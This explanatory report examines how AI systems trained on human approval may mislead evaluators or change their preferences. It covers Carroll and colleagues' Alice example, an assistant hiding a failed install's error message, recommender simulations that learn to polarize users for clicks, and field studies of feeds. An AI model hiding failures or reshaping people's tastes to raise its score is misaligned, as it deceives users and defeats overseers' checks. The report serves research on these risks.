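# Influencing the person whose approval is both the measurement and the goal

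## What is different when a person's approval is both the measurement and the goal?

Many computer systems exist to please the people who use them, and their makers judge them by asking or guessing whether those people are pleased. A recommender system picks which films, videos or posts a user sees next from a stock too large to browse. A chatbot answers questions in conversation. In both cases, the company records someone's approval (a star rating, a thumbs-up, a click), and its engineers adjust the system to get more of it. The person whose judgment is recorded is the *evaluator*, who may be an ordinary user or a paid rater, and the record is the *approval signal*. Such systems are common in daily life. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a 2015 figure that Netflix's recommender influences the choice of about 80% of the hours streamed there.

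The same systems also affect the people who judge them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that developers tune chatbots largely on short-term signals such as conversational ratings, while repeated conversation can shape how people think, learn and understand themselves. If a system changes a person's tastes or standards so that they approve more readily, the recorded approval rises along with the real approval that was the goal, so the score doesn't show that anything is wrong.

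Ordinarily, a measurement is separate from the goal, so people can discover tampering by checking the goal directly. Suppose a landlord has promised to heat a room to 20 degrees, and a thermometer on the wall is used to check. If he holds a candle under the thermometer, the reading rises but the room stays cold, and anyone who walks in can feel it.

Economists and computer scientists treat such cases as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures by mechanism. The candle fits its category of metric manipulation, in which someone sets the metric directly and leaves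 the goal alone, as when a teacher changes pupils' marks without teaching them anything. A fresh exam would expose the teacher, because what the pupils know is separate from their marks.

### Three ways to raise the reading

Now put a person's satisfaction in the place of the room. Write θ (theta) for the evaluator's *evaluative state*, meaning whatever in them settles how they judge an outcome: tastes, values, beliefs, mood. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the same letter for what they call the person's cognitive state, and R_θ for the scale of values that goes with it. The goal V and the reading M are then

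V = R_θ(outcome)

M = R_θ(what the person believes the outcome to be)

R_θ stands in both lines. The room and the thermometer had no such part in common.

A system can raise M by *improving the outcome*. The person gets something better and sees that it is better, so V and M both rise. It can also raise M by *misleading the person* about the outcome, which leaves V unchanged. Or it can *change the person*, which moves θ so that the same outcome has a higher value, and V and M both rise, as in the first case.

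Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics of misleading. In their example an assistant installs software by typing commands, the installation fails, and the assistant diverts the error message to a place where the user never sees it. A user who takes silence for success gives the run a good mark. For any course of events Lang and colleagues compute its true value and the value the evaluator expects, given what they saw and what they believe about the rest. Any excess of the expected value over the true one is the overestimation error. In the notation above that is M − V, whenever the difference is positive. Misleading the person opens this gap. Changing the person leaves it at zero however large the change, so an auditor who looks for overestimation will find none. (Lang and colleagues assume an evaluator with fixed values, so the possibility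 does not arise in their model.)

In Manheim and Garrabrant's catalogue, the case most similar to a changed θ is intervention on a shared cause of the goal and the metric. In their example, a teacher drills general test-taking skill. Pupils then do better on two different tests, but their scores on one predict their scores on the other less well. Similarly, an evaluator could come to like everything and rate it all highly, so that their ratings no longer distinguish good service from bad.

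The line between misleading a person and changing them is less clear than the formulas suggest, because θ includes beliefs. In this report, beliefs about what happened go inside the brackets, and everything else that affects the judgment goes into θ. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say a reward function has changed when only someone's beliefs about the world have changed. They also concede that nobody has a good way to separate the two in practice, since people's feedback mixes preferences with mood, appetite and error.

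### Alice and her assistant

The standard example also comes from Carroll and colleagues. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. In the troubling version of the story, the developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging good habits. The assistant therefore soothes her worries, and Alice ends up genuinely satisfied, routinely eating fast food without guilt.

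Some invented scores from 0 to 10 show the structure. Alice starts out on healthy but dull meals.

| What the assistant does | Reading M | Goal V, by Alice as she then is | The same outcome, by the earlier Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders dull healthy meals | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Improves the outcome: finds better healthy meals | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Misleads her: orders fast food under a healthy label | 8 | 1 | 1 |
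| Changes her: soothes her worries, then orders fast food | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The false label produces a gap of seven points between M and V, which an honest list of ingredients would reveal. In the bottom row, M and V agree. Only the earlier Alice's column shows a loss, and nobody collects that column because the earlier Alice is no longer there to ask when the rating comes in. A company that ranked these four courses of action by M would put the soothing first, and it would do the same even if it had perfect access to V and ranked them by that instead.

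In the bottom row, Alice is assumed to know what she is eating and what it does to her, and to have stopped minding. If the assistant had calmed her by falsely telling her that fast food was harmless, it would also have misled her. Not every change in preference is suspect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and raises concern only about large or rapid shifts that a system drives. If the assistant had taught Alice to love lentils, M and V would have risen in the same way, but few people would object. The scores can't determine whether to count Alice's preferences from before or after the change, or what makes influence on her legitimate.

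### Goals in the person and goals outside

Alice's case is less clear than it first appears because she wanted both to be healthier and to get help she would be content with. Her health is a fact about her body. Her cholesterol won't fall just because she stops minding it, and a doctor who measured it would see at once that something had gone wrong. Her contentment is in θ, and a doctor cannot check it from the outside in that way.

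Some goals lie outside the person, such as a correct answer, working software or a car's arrival at its destination. For these goals, V does not depend on θ. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. The passenger is still in the wrong street. Likewise, if a chatbot persuades a rater that a faulty proof is sound, or wears down the rater's standards until any proof will do, the proof stays faulty. Changing the evaluator makes the measurement wrong without changing the proof, so a second mathematician can still find the error. A second diner can't check Alice's enjoyment of a dish in the same way, because whether the second diner likes it is poor evidence about whether Alice does.

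A lot of what people ask of chatbots falls between the two. *Position* (2026), a paper on emotional and personal advice, describes today's objective as whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn. It proposes using delayed measures instead, such as clarity, regret and progress toward goals. Progress can be an outside fact, such as whether the user finished a degree, but regret is a judgment, so a system that changes what a person regrets also changes that measure.

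Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one "true reward function" that defines what is truly good for them. More practically, they argue that engineers could not learn it by collecting feedback even if it existed, because people never reach the fully informed and unbiased state in which they would report it. If there is such a fact about Alice, her approval is only a measurement of it, and the assistant has made that measurement inaccurate. Even so, the existence of that fact may not change how a system scored by approval behaves.

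### How a machine comes to pursue the reading

None of this requires a machine with intentions. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Its *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward the training takes into account, and a program with a horizon of one step is *myopic*.

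Whether the system would gain by changing Alice depends on its horizon, the number of weeks over which her ratings are added up. Suppose she rates the fast food 1 a week for the first two weeks, then 9 a week once the soothing has worked, while she would rate good healthy meals 8 every week. Over ten weeks, fast food with soothing scores 74 and healthy meals score 80. Over twenty weeks, the totals are 164 and 160. At the longer horizon there is an *influence incentive*, meaning that changing the person would raise the system's score, whether or not the system ever learns to do it.

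Everitt and colleagues studied the same structure in machines whose reward comes from software. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, which corresponds to changing θ, from tampering with its input, which corresponds to misleading the person. In one of their toy worlds, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out, and two floor tiles set how much reward each object brings. The best policy for a standard agent is to step on the tiles until both rocks and diamonds bring reward, then gather both. The designers can see that this is a failure because they wrote down the intended reward separately, and it counts every rock against the agent. If the agent changes a user's tastes instead of tiles, there is no separate standard unless someone decides that an earlier or imagined version of the user should supply it.

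Chatbots are trained partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a second model (the *reward model*) to predict the raters' choices. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(β(G_A − G_B)), where G is the value of an answer to the rater, β reflects how reliably the rater picks the better one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Given unlimited comparisons by a rater who sees everything, these probabilities determine G up to an additive constant, a result that Lang and colleagues take from earlier work. The result assumes a single, fixed G. If the rater's values have changed before the comparisons are made, the method recovers the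 changed values just as accurately.

The reward model is a stand-in for the raters, so Goodhart's law applies to it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the reward model's score typically keeps rising while the score from a more trustworthy "gold" model first improves and then falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends, among other checks, testing the finished system against human judgments held back from training. That works against a chatbot that exploits flaws in its reward model, but not when the held-back judgments come from a person the system has already changed, because those judgments will agree with the score.

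### Why a click is weaker evidence than a rating

So far, M has been the evaluator's honest judgment of what they think they got. Most approval signals are much worse than that. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes the usual division between explicit feedback, where people rate things or answer questions, and implicit feedback, where the system infers a preference from what they do. Explicit feedback can be favourable or unfavourable, but designers typically read implicit feedback as favourable only.

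*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of potato chips to explain why behavior can be a poor measure of what people want. A party host sees that a guest has emptied the bowl and must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. In the paper's model of a media user, an impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self decides whether to stay only when that impulse is absent. Longer sessions would mean happier users if there were no impulsive self, but its presence means that sessions can grow longer while the reflective self gets less out of them. This happens even though the platform in the model aims only to improve the user's well-being.

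*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides field evidence of such a gap. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and asked them about the tweets that the platform's ranking, which predicts engagement, would have shown them, and about the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. The tweets chosen by the ranking were angrier than the latest ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

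A considered rating gets closer to R_θ because it asks the person directly and they can say no, but such ratings are scarce. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, a satisfaction question accompanies about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, or less than one answer per ten thousand views. Chen and colleagues found that when the film site MovieLens asked members how much they expected to like particular films, 98.8% of 3.0 million prompts went unanswered. Platforms therefore still rely on behaviour, which gives some indication of satisfaction. The Kuaishou team found that viewers who answered "satisfied" also engaged more than usual with the video.

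Ratings are also imperfect measurements. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions, and that showing people a predicted rating pulls their own rating toward it. Asking better questions, more often and without showing a prediction, would narrow the gap between the signal and the judgment. It would not address a changed θ, because even the most careful questionnaire would accurately record that the later Alice is content.

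## How can a system learn to change people without being told to?

Alice's assistant is a thought experiment, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar charge against software that was already running. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* considers a social media feed whose algorithm maximizes click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell argues that showing users what they like works less well than changing them so that their clicks become easier to predict. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He writes that the algorithm learns to "modify the state of its environment—in this case, the user's mind". Ashton and Franklin (2022) give that sentence as the origin of their paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*.

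A system that chooses which posts to show can get more clicks from a user whose preferences are more predictable. Suppose one user clicks on half of the left-wing posts she sees and half of the right-wing ones, while another clicks on nine in ten of one kind and one in ten of the other. Given an even mixture, both click half the time. But once the system learns which kind the second user prefers, it can show only that kind and average 0.9 clicks per post, while it can never average more than 0.5 with the first user. If some sequence of posts could make the first user's preferences like the second's, the clicks gained afterward might outnumber those lost along the way. A training method that credits early posts with later clicks could find such a sequence.

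Russell went on to blame such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism and perhaps the eventual end of NATO. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a reasonable reply. The poster accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubts that today's systems do. Making a person more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would probably be too small to detect against random noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The poster also points out that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel makes their next clicks easier to guess without changing what they want.

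### When an influence incentive is possible

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use a diagram of cause and effect to tell whether training could find a strategy that involves changing people. A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows from causes to effects. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for the score it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. In the paper's recommendation example, the system sees a model of the user's original opinions and decides which posts to show. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and the posts and later opinions together determine the clicks.

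Now take the best policy available to the system and leave the posts it shows as they are, but imagine that the user's opinions had developed as they would have after some other posts. If the expected number of clicks changes, the opinions are a means by which the system can affect its score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. In symbols, there is such an incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

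E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the score, E is the expected value given what the system has observed, and X_d is the value that X would take under a different decision d.

They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive of this kind over X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. With no path from the decision to X, the system can't change X, and with no path from X to the score, changing X gains it nothing. To prove the other direction, they show how to choose numbers for any diagram with such a path so that the incentive exists. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions don't, because no post can alter the past, though a system that could set them would gain from doing so.

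When approval is the goal, an arrow runs from θ, the person's evaluative state, to the rating, whatever the engineers do. The path from the system's action to the rating is complete if another arrow runs from the action to θ, as it usually does when the system's whole output is things for people to read, watch or discuss.

The criterion establishes only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues say it can't compare the strength of one incentive with another. It also doesn't cover side effects. A system can change people a great deal without gaining from it, and *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that even myopic recommenders can shift preferences systematically.

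### User tampering

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied the path criterion to news and social media feeds. In their example, two students have each seen the same three articles about politics at their university and clicked on all three. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but the first student is much more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A correct diagram therefore needs a hidden variable, corresponding to θ here, for the user's preferences, opinions and interests, which the records leave out.

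Two arrows attach to it. One runs from each recommendation to the user's later θ, because what people read affects them, and the other runs from θ to the next record of clicks, from which the system computes its reward. Together they make a path from recommendation to reward through the user. Engineers can't delete the second arrow by hiding the click history from the system, because a system without that history could not plan ahead, which was the reason for using reinforcement learning in the first place. (The reward in this picture is a fixed count of clicks, and the user is part of the environment. Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that published remedies for reward tampering do not carry over.)

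They call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender if the path exists and some change in the user's θ would raise the expected reward. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy picks a different recommendation from the one it would have picked after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect users.

The second definition is much broader than "tampering" suggests, because it covers any behavior that depends on changing the user, whether or not the change is welcome. For example, a recommender might show someone a beginner's guide to chess because beginners often grow to love the game. That would count as exploiting user tampering, since the recommender would have shown something else if users' tastes were fixed.

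Evans and Kasirzadeh built a small simulation to test whether an ordinary algorithm would find such a policy. A recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for every click. Each user consists of three click probabilities, one per source. There are five users: a strong left user (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), a moderate left user (0.3, 0.25, 0.1), a centrist (0.2, 0.4, 0.2), and strong and moderate right users who mirror the two on the left. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's posts rises, to a maximum of 0.75. The recommender's input is six running counts, of posts shown and posts clicked for each source, and it has no access to the probabilities themselves.

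The learning method was *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of all the reward that will follow if the system takes action a in situation s. After each step it moves that estimate toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

This is the reward r just received plus the best estimate for the next situation, s′. The *discount factor* γ sets how much later rewards count. At 0, the system considers only the immediate reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh used 0.999, so a click twenty posts later counts for 98% of a click now. The estimates for late posts settle early, and their value then passes back one step at a time to earlier posts, so a post with a one-in-ten chance of a click can end up with a higher estimate than a post with a four-in-ten chance.

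After training, the learned policy ran for 10,000 episodes with each user. For the two left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing posts, which served to identify the user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely click. In the remaining half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now much more likely to click. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not in the training set, including an extreme left user who started with a 0.5 probability of clicking on left-wing posts and 0.05 for the rest.

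Centrists were the exception. No post changes a centrist's tastes in this simulation, and the policy showed centrists a mix of posts that matched their initial preferences, with no middle phase. They are a useful control because the learner and the reward are the same and only the possibility of influence is missing. They are also the closest the experiment comes to the world without influence that the second definition requires. For the other users, Evans and Kasirzadeh infer exploitation from the pattern of recommendations.

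### What the detour is worth

The strong left user illustrates the incentive to change someone's tastes. Thirty left-wing posts, each with a 0.4 chance of a click, bring 12 expected clicks. If the system instead starts with ten right-wing posts, each with a 0.1 chance, and these raise the user's click rate for left-wing posts to 0.75, the expected total is 16 clicks, 1 from the first ten posts and 15 from the twenty left-wing posts that follow. If the user's tastes had stayed the same, this second set of thirty posts would have brought only 9.

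Ten posts is an illustrative figure, and slightly optimistic. In the paper's appendix, each opposing post multiplies the user's click probability for their own side by a random factor averaging 1.055. At that average rate, ten posts would raise the probability from 0.4 to about 0.68, and it would take twelve to reach 0.75. The appendix formula caps the probability at 1.0 and the main text caps it at 0.75, but with average growth this changes the best total by less than a quarter of a click. The table also counts the eight opening posts, split evenly between centrist and left-wing, that are used to find out who the user is.

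| Posts shown to the strong left user | Expected clicks | Clicks from the same posts at the original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 left | 12 | 12 |
| 10 right, then 20 left (illustration) | 16 | 9 |
| 12 right, then 18 left (appendix rule) | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| 8 to profile, then 22 left | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 8 to profile, 7 right, then 15 left (appendix rule) | 11.4 | 8.7 |

After profiling, the best number of opposing posts to show is seven, which fits the learned sequence well. Showing them would add only 2.7 clicks if the recommender had the user's profile from the start, and it adds only about 0.6 when the recommender has to profile the user first.

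This helps to explain what Evans and Kasirzadeh found when they compared the learned policy with a crude baseline, which recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to the source with the best record so far. The baseline earned a similar total. They take this as a sign that safer policies could have earned nearly as much, yet training converged on the tampering policy every time they repeated it. The baseline also changes users, though by accident. Its ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, enough to lift the strong left user's rate from 0.4 to about 0.48.

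Evans and Kasirzadeh based their rule on research in which exposure to the opposing side hardened people's views, and they say they simplified it. In their simulation, opposing posts always strengthen a partisan's preference for their own side, and nothing else changes users, who never get bored, leave, or change their minds. These assumptions guarantee that the detour through opposing posts increases total clicks. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm finds the detour from click counts alone, but it can't show that real people's preferences shift in this way, or shift enough for the detour to increase clicks.

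This learner also differs from an industrial one. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose simple, tabular Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network version that a large platform would need has no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless policy. Their closing claim, that a media recommender built entirely on reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable, seems too strong for this evidence. Their argument does support the claim that almost any such system that counts clicks could learn to change its users. How often real systems do this, and how much harm results, are still open questions.

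### Incentives that a training method hides or reveals

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that nobody meant to look ahead, unlike those that use Q-learning with a discount factor near 1. The paper uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a program's inputs caused by its own behavior. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better, or because its users have become easier to predict. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

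A feed's users can become easier to predict because their interests change or because the hard-to-predict users leave. When those users leave, prediction accuracy improves without any change in the people who stay, so rising accuracy together with a more uniform audience is poor evidence that individuals have changed.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive exists and how it affects a learner. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden* from that learner. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too weak, has too little data, or is rewarded more for doing something else. The last possibility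 is close to the forum poster's doubt about Russell.

To detect revealed incentives, researchers designed tasks so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed should pursue it. In the supervised learning task, a program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and is penalized by the squared error. If the program isn't trying to influence the numbers, its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current error and removes the other number's variance from the next error, so it reduces the total error whenever that variance exceeds 0.25. A program fails the test if it learns to do this.

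Ordinary training passes the test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the present error, which is lowest when the prediction is zero. Krueger and colleagues then put the same learners inside *population-based training*, a common technique in which many copies learn in parallel. At intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but large populations often failed the test. A learner whose prediction happens to lie above 0.5 does well later in the interval, when its other target varies less, so the procedure copies it. Larger populations were more likely to contain such a learner, and shorter intervals made selection more frequent.

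A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but gains it a full point on the next step. The learners had a discount factor of 0, so they should have ignored the later point and defected. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Plain Q-learning, which has no outer selection, also did so in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a specially arranged starting point. An agent that rarely changes its move usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are high, so it can credit its present move with a benefit that the previous one earned. Setting the horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee a myopic system.

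Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts what each visitor will click. Whatever article it puts on top, that type of user becomes more interested in the topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Interests and audience therefore shift under any recommender. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above 60%, and below that level population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training. That is what one would expect if a learner has to be fairly good at the task before it can profit from changing its users. (Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment largely cured the two simple tests but not the news site.)

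As in the tampering simulation, the researchers wrote the users' susceptibility into the code. The results also held only when the audience changed faster than its interests did. The experiments still show that a step engineers think of as tuning can change which incentives a system acts on, even when the stated objective stays the same.

### What large platforms train for

These arguments would matter little if real recommenders optimized only for the next click. Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe longer horizons on several very large services, though they don't show how common this is across the industry. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test on 40 million users of a video platform, in which a reinforcement-learning policy for whole sessions produced 15.81% more long watches (ten seconds or more) than a policy that maximized only the next step. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author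 Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to raise the long-run value of the tie between each viewer and each creator. It reports that a test on 20% of users of the short-video feed in late 2024 raised weekly retention by 0.021%.

The image-sharing site Pinterest uses a different method. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranking model trained partly on whether people return to an item up to seven days later, which the company tested for two months with about 12 million users in each group. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe a broader scheme that Pinterest has deployed on its home feed, related items, search and notifications. They consider reinforcement learning hard to run in production because it needs a lot of data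 and must choose among an enormous number of items, so they train ordinary prediction models to estimate what a user will do later. One of the rewards adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation until the session ends, giving less weight to later ones.

A system can learn to influence its users even without reinforcement learning. If an item makes people want more of the same, the saves that follow it count toward its reward, and the model learns to rank it higher. An item can also earn a high reward because the people who saw it were already keen, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

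Pinterest's way of choosing among rewards also partly resembles the outer selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The engineers set the weight of each predicted reward outside the ranking model and judge the result in live tests lasting weeks. Wang and colleagues first launched a penalty for items that users opened and left within a second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often, so the team changed the threshold for those users and tried again. The version that survives this process is the one that did best on weeks of user behavior, regardless of the horizon of the model inside it. By analogy with population-based training, such a process could favor a version that changes its users, although the Pinterest results don't show that it has.

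One of Pinterest's rewards applies when a user engages with an item unlike anything in their established interests, and the engineers doubled the weight of such cases in training. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged in two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%. Some of those people may have found something they would always have liked, while others may have acquired a new taste, and the pins they saved don't show which happened.

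## Do recommender systems change what real users want or believe?

To find out whether a feed changes its users, researchers have to give different feeds to similar people and then measure the people themselves. Several teams have done this with users of X (formerly Twitter), Facebook and Spotify, and with a working imitation of YouTube. The idea that algorithms change people combines three claims. Good evidence for one may have no bearing on the others, so the results can't simply be counted for or against the whole idea.

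The weakest claim is that a feed has an *exposure effect*, meaning that it alters what people watch, do or feel while they are using it. A supermarket that moves its sweets to the checkout has an exposure effect on sales, even if no customer likes sweets more than before. A stronger claim is that the feed causes a *lasting change* in θ, so that a taste or an attitude stays different after the feed stops. To test this, researchers must measure the person and then measure again once exposure has ended. Russell makes a still stronger claim, which can be called *selection for influence*, that an algorithm learns to change people because changed people bring it more clicks. Measuring users alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how the system came to behave as it does.

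### Effects while people are using a feed

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looks like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, each participant watched an opening video and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video on the balanced version of the site, and three did on the slanted version. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

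The slanted menu changed what people watched. It raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. But someone clicking at random would have shown the same kind of shift. A random clicker on the slanted site picks the opening video's side 75% of the time at the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53% as the menu follows the clicks. That averages about 62%, against 50% on the balanced site, and Liu and colleagues give the same gap of about 12 points. So the menu could account for the whole change in viewing, with everyone's preferences exactly as they were. (Participants weren't in fact clicking at random. Liberals and conservatives chose their own side's videos 4 to 5 points more often than chance would produce, on either version.)

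Feeds also affect how people feel in the moment. Milli and colleagues asked their 806 Twitter users how each tweet made them feel, just after they read it. Tweets picked by the engagement ranking left readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier than the latest tweets from accounts they followed. They also left readers a little happier, sadder and more anxious, and made them feel worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted the extra happiness, but they had expected less anger, sadness and anxiety.

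Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied whether such feelings last after people stop scrolling. (*Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.) In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostility toward opponents or democratic norms, such as support for partisan violence, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

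Participants used an ordinary feed for three days before the week-long treatment began. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the user's own politics, about five a day for the median participant. Participants rated their emotions on a 100-point scale in response to questions inside the feed. Anger fell by 5.1 points with fewer hostile posts and rose by 5.1 points with more, and sadness changed in the same directions by about 4 points.

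The survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues think the emotional effects were probably short-lived. The survey was also a less precise measure, since people reported how often they had felt each emotion on social media over the past week by choosing from only five answers. Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014, also concerned mood, the part of θ that one would expect to recover fastest.

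### Effects on attitudes

The effect on feelings about the other party lasted a little longer than the effect on anger. On the day after the experiment ended, Piccardi and colleagues asked people how warmly they felt toward members of the opposing party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Removing hostile posts had warmed their feelings by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding hostile posts had cooled them by 2.48 (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals only just exclude zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to three years or more of change in American partisan feeling, but that is less dramatic than it sounds because it implies a national trend of only about 0.7 degrees a year. Nobody asked again, so we don't know whether the shifts lasted a week.

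A longer experiment used X's own ranking. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed, with the newest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which also added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

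Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Similarly, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky, compared with 33%. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

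Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. Hodler's university, St.Gallen, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while political identities take longer than a few weeks to change. This fits *Constructive Alignment*, which sorts preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. A view of Zelensky belongs to θ because it affects how someone judges the next post about Ukraine, but it is much less fundamental than a value.

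Liu and colleagues found even less movement. They scored people's views on gun control or the minimum wage from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted menu moved these scores significantly in only one of the first three experiments, by 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose opening video was conservative. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, so a big immediate effect would have shown up. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed at one level of extremity or grew more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference, but the side the videos took did shift moderates somewhat, so the questions could detect persuasion when it happened.

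### Effects on tastes

Politics gets most of the attention, but recommenders mainly serve people's tastes. Three studies of Spotify listeners offer evidence on whether those tastes change.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues) reports the largest study by far, a two-week field experiment in 2019 on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries. None of them had streamed a podcast on Spotify before. Spotify put a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. Half of the users saw podcasts that a neural network had picked based on their music listening, and the rest saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalized picks raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 29%, narrowed the range of categories each person listened to, and made users' podcast listening less alike. Some of the effect also appeared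 in parts of the app where the recommendations hadn't changed.

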